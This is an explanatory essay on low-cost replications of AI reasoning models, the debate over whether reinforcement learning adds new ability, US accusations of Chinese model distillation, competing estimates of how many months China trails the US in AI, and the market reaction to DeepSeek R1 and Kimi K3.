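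Teams that replicate a model still have to experiment. When NovaSky added programming examples to its mathematics examples, Sky-T1's AIME score fell from 43.3% to 36.7%. The team restored the score by adding harder problems of both kinds. Smaller starting models gave disappointing results. One with 14 billion parameters improved only from 42.6% to 46.3% on a programming test.

The largest saving comes from the free base model. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb that Epoch AI applied to DeepSeek-V3, six operations per active parameter per token, gives this for the 32-billion-parameter version:

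6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

The "$50" and "$450" models started from a model that Alibaba had already paid to train, with slightly more computing than the "$5.6 million" V3 needed. The 3-billion-parameter model behind TinyZero would have taken about a tenth as much computing to train, which would still cost several hundred thousand dollars.

A stronger model's answers are also very good training data. In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong, whereas a worked example shows every step, including steps the student model would rarely have found by itself. But the student tends to end up a little below its teacher. Sky-T1 scored 43.3% on AIME against QwQ's 50.0%, and s1 scored 56.7% against Gemini's 60.0%. Sky-T1 did beat QwQ on the science test, so the teacher's performance isn't a strict limit, but this tendency makes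 distillation a better way to catch up than to take the lead.

### New ability, or better use of an old one?

The s1 team suggested that 1,000 examples were enough because the base model's original training had already included a great deal of reasoning, and the examples merely activated an ability it already had. If that is right, such replications are cheap because someone else paid to create that ability. Researchers disagree about how far this explanation holds, especially for reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the debate as "fundamental and unresolved".

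The usual way to test it is to let a model try each problem many times. Its pass@*k* score is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate on a single attempt to 50%, the score improves greatly even though the model could already solve the problem. On this definition, training adds an ability only if it raises pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, when *k* is large.

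Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on models from several families, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given dozens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, further training raised the share of problems solved on one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved in 256 attempts.

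A model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems the base model had solved in one test. They found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. Results were similar in programming, where a lucky guess would rarely pass all the checks. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that the training had mostly made the model produce them more often.

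Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs did better than its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Distillation had apparently taught it to solve problems the base model couldn't.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same for ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it lowered the share of problems solved in 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then added three rounds of help from a teacher model. In each round, they identified the problems the student model could barely solve or not solve at all, trained it on the teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and resumed reinforcement learning. This raised the share by 9.8 points over the base models, because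 the small amount of distillation gave the student enough occasional successes for reinforcement learning to build on.

The best evidence for the other side comes from artificial problems, where researchers know exactly what a model has seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters according to fixed rules. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter. The harder problems took too many steps to fit within its length limit, so it could solve them only by finding valid shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can turn "bae" straight into "a".

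The original model solved 14 of 80 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It repeatedly used shortcuts that were not in its training data. Training the model to copy its own successful answers worked less well, because many of them also contained invalid steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

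These results are more compatible with those of Yue and colleagues than they seem. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning adds ability only when the original training covered the task thinly and the practice problems are at the edge of what the model can do. Base models have already seen huge amounts of school mathematics and ordinary programming, so reinforcement learning has little left to add in the subjects most researchers test.

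The two sides also mean somewhat different things by a "new ability". Abdulsalam's model already knew every rule and learned to combine them, which could be called a new skill or a better use of old ones. People similarly combine known steps when they learn mathematics. Either way, going from one success in a hundred attempts to one in two is valuable, because most users can't check a hundred answers to find the right one.

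None of these experiments used reinforcement learning on a scale close to that of the leading companies, so they don't show how much it adds there. They do support the modest conclusion that, in the replications of early 2025, most of the ability on familiar mathematics came from a base model or a teacher model, and the small sum in the headline paid for bringing out that ability.

### Alpaca and the false promise of imitation

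Something similar had happened two years earlier, in March 2023, when a Stanford group released Alpaca, made from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The group paid OpenAI less than $500 to have one of its models generate 52,000 examples of following instructions, and spent less than $100 on training. In a blind comparison by members of the group, Alpaca did about as well as the OpenAI model. The group warned that Alpaca often got facts wrong, but dozens of imitations followed, and many people concluded that the leading companies could not protect their advantage.

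Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, the models improved little or not at all, except on tasks that closely resembled their training examples. They reproduced ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but not its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would do better to build stronger base models.

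Developers then built stronger base models. Qwen2.5 was trained on up to 18 times as much text as the LLaMA model behind Alpaca, with far more mathematics and code. Alpaca's teacher model mostly gave short answers, while QwQ and Gemini supplied long chains of reasoning, which a student model can learn to produce. Researchers also rely more on tests with checkable answers, so a confident style now does little to raise a model's score.

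Sky-T1 and s1 made real gains in mathematics, so the 2023 result doesn't show that they were frauds. But part of that result still seems to hold. Both models did worst, relative to o1-preview, on the science test, which requires more specialist knowledge, and a few thousand examples of reasoning can't supply much of that knowledge.

### The dispute over distillation

American companies and officials believe that Chinese developers have done the same thing on a vastly larger scale, secretly and against the rules. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of it as early as January 2025. In February 2026 it told Congress of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million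 exchanges with Claude, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

The American government made the same accusation in April, in a White House memo about "industrial-scale campaigns", and repeated it about Kimi K3 in July. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop, a security news site. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation.

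China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The description of the technique is accurate, as Sky-T1 and s1 show. But the Americans object to fake accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's general point doesn't address. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that the leading American labs distil their own large models into smaller ones, not each other's.

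Chinese commentators and officials also say that Americans borrow from China. In July, Beijing accused American firms of training on Chinese models' outputs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, described prominent American developers who had built products on Chinese open models. Building on a model published for that purpose is quite different from evading a ban, but it shows that technology flows both ways.

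Moonshot's best-known reply was about timing. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote that Anthropic's Fable 5 "went public on July 1" and that K3 came out 15 days later, and joked that training a new frontier model in that time deserved a world record (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The timing is good evidence that K3 isn't simply a copy of Fable 5, since Moonshot couldn't have done the main training in two weeks. But developers usually add a stronger model's answers near the end of training, which can be quick. NovaSky's training run took less than a day. Moonshot would also have had much longer to learn from older versions of Claude.

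DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples, but it didn't publish the training data that could support this denial. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, still called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication" in a *Nature* news article that Scientific American reprinted.

### What outsiders can establish

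The companies' records are the strongest evidence that large-scale querying took place. Anthropic can count exchanges and look for accounts that behave alike, and its figures are specific enough that it would be embarrassed if they were wrong. But it competes with the firms it accuses and hasn't made its records public. The records also can't show what a Chinese company did with the answers.

McGuire cited K3's own output, which often identifies the model as Claude and resembles Fable 5's in wording. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a model can pick up Claude's name and phrases from the large amount of Claude-written text on the web. Similarities specific to Fable 5 would be harder to explain this way, because the web can't have contained much of its writing when Moonshot was preparing K3. But a reader would need to see how often they occur and whether other models share them.

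OpenAI was at first more cautious than the White House. In July, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to know whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By the end of September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of distilling them on a wide scale, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

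Even if all the querying happened as described, it's unclear how much it helped. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3's base model. But DeepSeek used only 800,000 examples, a twentieth of the number of exchanges, to turn that base model into R1. Distillation on this scale could therefore make a large difference to post-training, but it couldn't replace the expensive stage before it. McGuire accepts that distillation covers only part of the process. This is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, unless the agencies mean only post-training.

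The agencies also claimed that distillation had allowed DeepSeek to understate V3's cost at $5.6 million (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). If DeepSeek got free data from OpenAI, that figure leaves out one more cost, but DeepSeek's count of its own GPU-hours, which outsiders' calculations support, wouldn't change. Osmonbekov reports a rival explanation from Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, who credits Chinese labs with cheaper ways for a model to handle long texts. The two explanations can both be true, because better engineering lowers computing costs and distillation improves the data.

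Shen reported that several AI researchers objected to the word "theft" on X, saying that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. Whether breaking a company's terms of service amounts to stealing is a legal question, and answering it wouldn't help us judge how good Moonshot's engineers are.

Judging by the evidence so far, some Chinese companies probably collected American models' outputs on a large scale. Nobody outside those companies knows how much worse their models would be without those outputs. Only Moonshot could test this directly for K3, by training it again without the disputed data.

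### What replications are good for

Lewis Tunstall, one of the paper's referees, found DeepSeek's denial more believable after other labs succeeded with the company's published method. Their success removes one reason for suspicion, that the method was too simple to have produced R1, but it doesn't prove what DeepSeek did.

TinyZero was an early and very small test of the same kind. Within a week of R1's release, it showed doubters that rewarding right answers could teach a model to check its own work, in a run that cost $30. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because the method can give poor results when the starting model is unsuitable, as Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with Llama later showed. Gandhi's group could run that experiment so soon because Pan's group had published its code. NovaSky also gave away its code, its model and all 17,000 examples. Sun thought that nearly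 all the research on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might owe something to R1.

The replications also showed how quickly a company can lose exclusive control of a technique. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. By January 2025, a university team could match it on mathematics tests, using a starting model and a teacher model that Alibaba had released for free. But OpenAI had released the full version of o1 in December, and it scored about 30 points higher than the team's model on AIME.

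## How many months behind: measuring the gap between countries

In the spring of 2026 there were at least three estimates of how far China was behind in AI. In DeepSeek's own tests, its V4 model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models roughly two months old. CAISI, the American government's testing center, ran different tests and found that V4 performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, described the gap as "effectively closed". On the public leaderboards it used, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

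None of these answers has to be wrong. They come from different tests, and the last one isn't a length of time at all.

### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI gave V4 nine tests in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To turn the results into one score, it borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

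σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI gave equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain. This method allows it to compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

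The scores are easiest to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For any given task, the ratio of two models' odds depends only on the difference in their ability. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead multiplies a model's odds by about three. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260, and V4 scored 800.

1260 − 800 = 460

460 ÷ 200 = 2.3

3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

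GPT-5.5 therefore has about 12.5 times V4's odds of solving a given task, though this doesn't make it 12.5 times as likely to succeed. On a task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 58% of the time. That should rise to 93% if V4 solves the task half the time, and to 99% if V4 solves it 90% of the time, so even a large difference in ability hardly shows on tests where both models solve most tasks.

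The table gives some of CAISI's results, as percentages.

| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 |
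| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |

V4 roughly matched or beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, so DeepSeek had some grounds for its claim. But V4 fell well behind on the first three tests, none of which DeepSeek had included in its own report.

One possible reason is that developers train their models towards well-known public tests, and can't see the questions in held-out benchmarks like ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. But V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public hacking test, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The kind of task probably matters too, since PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond require a model to work through many steps on a computer, while the science and mathematics tests mostly require a single answer.

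CAISI had found a similar pattern in November 2025 with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93.1% on one mathematics contest, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but solved 40.0% of the problems in Cybench, a hacking test, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

### Objections to the eight months

Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI that its tasks are fair. In the test, a model rewrites a working program in another programming language, and its score depends on how many hidden checks the new version passes. Publishing the tasks would let outsiders examine them but also let developers train on them. V4's result on ARC-AGI-2, a test from the non-governmental ARC Prize Foundation, gives some reassurance, because V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by almost the same margin on both tests.

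CAISI says that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, rather than picking tests on which V4 did badly. The measured lag still depends heavily on how the tests are weighted. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counts as much as all three mathematics contests together. The three tests on which V4 was furthest behind carry half the total weight, and other reasonable weights would give a shorter lag.

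CAISI's next major evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The lag fell from eight months to six partly because the new model was better and perhaps partly because the benchmarks no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly.

The most obvious objection is that an American agency is grading its country's rivals. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also administers the export controls on chips. It isn't clear which result the department would prefer, since a large gap suggests that the controls are working and a small one could justify tightening them. CAISI also tried to get good results from the Chinese models. It reproduced DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own scores on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the models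 correctly. For mathematics, it used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5% to 10% lower.

The best evidence against the charge of national bias comes from a private group, Epoch AI. On its Capabilities Index, V4 scores 149.2 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, so Epoch matched V4 with the same American model as CAISI did.

CAISI's other finding about GLM-5.2 is also a reason to be cautious about makers' own comparisons. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were released about nine and three weeks before it. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. GLM-5.2 was also well behind Opus 4.6, released in February.

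### How Epoch AI turns points into months

Epoch's index uses a similar method to CAISI's but works with whole benchmarks instead of single questions. For each benchmark, it estimates how much ability a model needs to score 50% and how steeply scores rise as ability increases. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and scales every other score relative to these two.

According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the index since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to about the start of 2026. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was widest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, released in March 2023.

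Epoch calculates the gap separately for every day. With its scores of 1 September 2026, the calculation for the day of Kimi K3's release goes like this:

1. The best Chinese model available on 16 July was K3, with 157.3 points.
2. Epoch treats two models as equal if they are within one point of each other. The best American model was no better than K3 until 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.6 points.
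3. From 5 March to 16 July is 133 days, or 4.4 months.

There are other reasonable ways to measure the gap. Counting from 5 February, the date of GPT-5.3 Codex, the best American model that K3 had clearly caught up with, gives 5.3 months. Another method is to divide the difference in points by the speed of progress. The American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and K3 was 5.2 points behind the leader at the time, Claude Fable 5, which gives 4.4 months.

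K3's score is an estimate, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. The American trend line passes through those scores in early December and mid-April, so K3 could be anywhere from about three to seven months behind. The data are therefore usually too imprecise to support a claim that one country has gained a month on the other.

The gap also grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. On 1 September K3 still had the highest Chinese score on the index, so by the same rule China was 5.9 months behind, though K3 had not changed since July. An estimate from the week of a major Chinese release will nearly always show a smaller gap than one from the week before. On 15 July, when the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the gap was 7.1 months, and K3 reduced it to 4.4 months overnight.

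Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. This comparison approximates one between China and the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones don't. Epoch used a more lenient rule here. It re-estimated the index many times from randomly redrawn benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the versions. If the open model had to score higher in the ordinary index, the average lag would be six months.

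The average difference was 8 points. With the frontier rising 14 points a year, that is nearly seven months, so one could report a gap of four, six or seven months from the same scores. Before the first reasoning models, when the frontier rose 6 points a year, an 8-point gain would have taken 16 months. Epoch says its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs don't always release their best models.

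### Why the percentages look so small

Many news stories give the gap as a percentage, which depends on where the scale starts. V4 is 37% behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale and 6% behind it on Epoch's, although both organizations think V4 performs like GPT-5. If Epoch subtracted 100 points from every score, the order of the models and the number of months between them would stay the same, but V4's deficit would grow from 6% to 16%.

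The same problem affects leaderboards such as Arena, a website where users give a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings with nearly the same formula that CAISI uses, except that it compares models with each other rather than with tasks. The best models have ratings of around 1,500, so a lead of 2.7% would be about 40 points, and users would choose the higher-rated model's answer in about 56% of direct comparisons. When the lead is this small, the top model can change often. The AI Index reported that American and Chinese models had traded places several times since early 2025, although American models never lost the lead on Epoch's index.

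Bloomberg Intelligence also estimates the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage. The gap averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026 and fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The June drop came after GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents. A falling percentage is decent evidence that Chinese models are catching up on the tests used. But as the leaders approach a perfect score, the percentage gap has to shrink even if their lead in months stays the same.

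### Kimi K3, first and a long way behind

Kimi K3 is the clearest example of conflicting measurements. After K3 was released on 16 July, Axios reported that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". It cited Arena, where K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader ranking of text answers, and third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and Sol.

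A week later, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the target's computer. The leading American models managed it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

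The institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The table sets these results beside others collected or calculated by scaling01, who wrote an analysis of the gap the day after K3's release.

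| Measurement | K3's result | Gap behind the American frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | First | None |
| Artificial Analysis's index | Third | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch's index | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), early result | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |
| ExploitBench | 32.2% against 76.2% | Probably 3 to 5 months |

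Each result is fair for what its test covers. Visitors to Arena liked the websites that K3 built. Artificial Analysis bases 58% of its index on agent work and fairly short programming tasks, at which K3 is very good. On that index, K3 scored above Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and below Fable 5, then 37 days old. Ryan Fedasiuk's description of the gap as "a matter of weeks" is therefore right for this kind of work. Epoch's index covers more subjects, including mathematics, where K3 was much weaker.

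The range in the last row of the table is rougher than the others. American models had improved at hacking extremely fast that spring, so K3's large deficit on ExploitBench may amount to only a few months. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 scored only 40.7% on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. K3 was therefore somewhat worse than GPT-5.5, which was almost three months older. It was better than GLM-5.2, whose overall hacking ability CAISI had compared to that of Opus 4.6, a model from early February. If the tests are comparable, K3 was between three and five months behind, about the same as in other fields.

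The two reports may have used slightly different settings, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one and 24.4% in the other. The institutes called their results preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure full ability, so ordinary users couldn't have got the same results from those models.

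Moonshot's own list of results shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of tests. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot did not claim that K3 was better than Sol, though a reader could conclude that from these counts. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks test either work with images or work by agents. Scaling01 points out that the list includes no test of hacking, biology or very long texts, and hardly any serious mathematics.

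Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind, and his best guess was six. He expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, partly because all its published scores came from its most thorough setting, in which it typically uses far more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol in similar tests. Most of the evidence fits an overall gap of about five months, down from seven the day before. China had "erased" the American lead, as the headline claimed, only in web design and a few other skills.

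### Choices that move the answer

Whether to trust votes or tests depends on what one wants to know. A company that needs attractive websites should probably care about Arena's votes. But users often can't tell which of two confident answers to a hard question is correct, as happened with ChatGPT's imitators in 2023. Tests with checkable answers avoid this problem, but their makers must decide in advance which tasks matter.

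The answer also depends on whether one counts models that the public can't use. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations access to its Mythos Preview model. Epoch has not scored it, but scaling01 estimates that it would score about 161 points, well above K3. But including it would hardly change the gap as people normally measure it, which is the time since American models passed K3's level. GPT-5.4 Pro had already done that in March.

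Mythos Preview matters much more when estimating how long China will take to reach the level that American labs have now. Scaling01 extended the trend of the best Chinese models and estimated that they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. Moonshot's own trend, which is faster, gave December 2026, about eight and a half months after the launch. A country can therefore be four or five months behind by the usual measure and still need nearly a year to catch up with the best existing model. These forecasts assume that progress continues at the same speed, but they are closer than the usual measure to what governments worry about.

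Release dates cause a similar problem. A lab that spends longer on safety tests will release the same model later, so its lead looks shorter. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. Scaling01 thinks more thorough testing by American companies could hide another month of the gap, though Moonshot may also have had K3 for some time before July. Comparing the dates when training finished would be fairer, but companies rarely publish them.

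Finally, an average can hide large differences between skills, and even for one skill, the measured gap can depend on the test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking in two ways in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, such as finding a particular flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6, which put it four months behind. On long attacks on simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind.

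The long attacks are closer to what a real attacker does, but AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them. It is also hard to tell whether a model that gets stuck halfway lacks a particular hacking skill or loses track of a long job. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk since 2025, while Epoch found that the general lag of open models had grown slightly, from an average of three months until October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Both could be right, since the two groups tested different skills with different methods. A general claim that the gap is closing or growing therefore relies on one of these measurements over the other.

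### The estimates of late 2026

The range of published estimates narrowed little in the autumn. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China three to 12 months behind, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which carried a Chinese translation of the report in September. Some of the report's main comparisons use Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, which came out in January and February, so it offers little evidence about K3 and its successors. The same month, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that a study by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had found a four-month lag.

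In October, Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell to about 3%, the lowest so far, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who thought China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. His first number is hard to reconcile with Epoch's data, in which the gap has never exceeded 14 months since 2023. The article acknowledged Chinese models' remaining weaknesses more openly than its headline did. In it, Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese government research academy, mentioned difficult reasoning and tool use, which were also V4's weakest areas in CAISI's tests.

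By the end of November, the prediction had reversed. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and linked this risk to export controls and the American crackdown on distillation. Both could well slow Chinese labs, especially if distillation helped them as much as American officials believe.

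A nine-month gap would be a large change from July, but it would not necessarily mean Chinese labs had slowed down. By Epoch's rule, K3 alone would be nine months behind on 5 December 2026, because GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March. Whether China is that far behind depends on how much better its newer models are than K3. V4.1 Flash helped lower Bloomberg's percentage, but we can't tell from a percentage how many months China gained from it.

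## What the stories did to markets, policy and public opinion

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, and the company lost $589 billion in value, a record for one day, according to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2026). The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, lost 3%. Shares in power companies such as Vistra and Constellation Energy also fell, because investors had expected them to profit from new data centers. Nvidia regained some of its loss the next day. A year later its shares were 58% above their price after the selloff and about 31% above their price before it.

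### The week's delay

Most of the facts behind the fall were already public. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost in December, and R1 had been available to download for a week. But public attention had grown. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) tracked American Google searches for "DeepSeek", which jumped on the day R1 was released, climbed all week and peaked on 28 January. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had also overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app chart, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of how posts about R1 spread on the social network.

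Analysts may have needed the week to test R1 and work out what it meant for chip sales. Investors with no opinion about DeepSeek may also have sold because everyone else seemed alarmed. Prices alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The fall in share prices was also news, so it probably caused some of the attention on 27 and 28 January.

Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, reported the next day that Wall Street thought the reaction was overdone. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was still calling it a "massive overreaction" a year later. By then analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to spend roughly $475 billion on capital projects in 2026, so the feared cut in spending had not happened. Selling may still have been a sensible response to the risk of a cut.

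### What a price reveals about belief

Suppose investors had ignored the possibility that efficient models would hurt Nvidia, and then began to take it seriously. If they think this has a probability *p* and would cut Nvidia's value by a fraction *L*, the share price should fall by *p* × *L*. A 17% fall could mean that investors saw a 34% chance of Nvidia losing half its value, or an 85% chance of it losing a fifth. These are very different beliefs about AI, and many others would produce the same fall.

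*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), an analysis by an economist at Italy's central bank, compares price changes around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3.

| | R1: 24 to 27 January 2025 | K3: 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX, an index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
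| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No figure | −35.1% |

In January 2025 shares in chip sellers fell sharply, while shares in Amazon and Meta, which buy enormous numbers of chips, rose slightly. This pattern fits a belief that AI developers would need fewer chips or pay less for them. If investors had thought American technology companies in general had lost to China, they would have sold Amazon and Meta too. Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) offered a similar view within days, describing the selloff as a "recalibration" of where the profits from AI would go.

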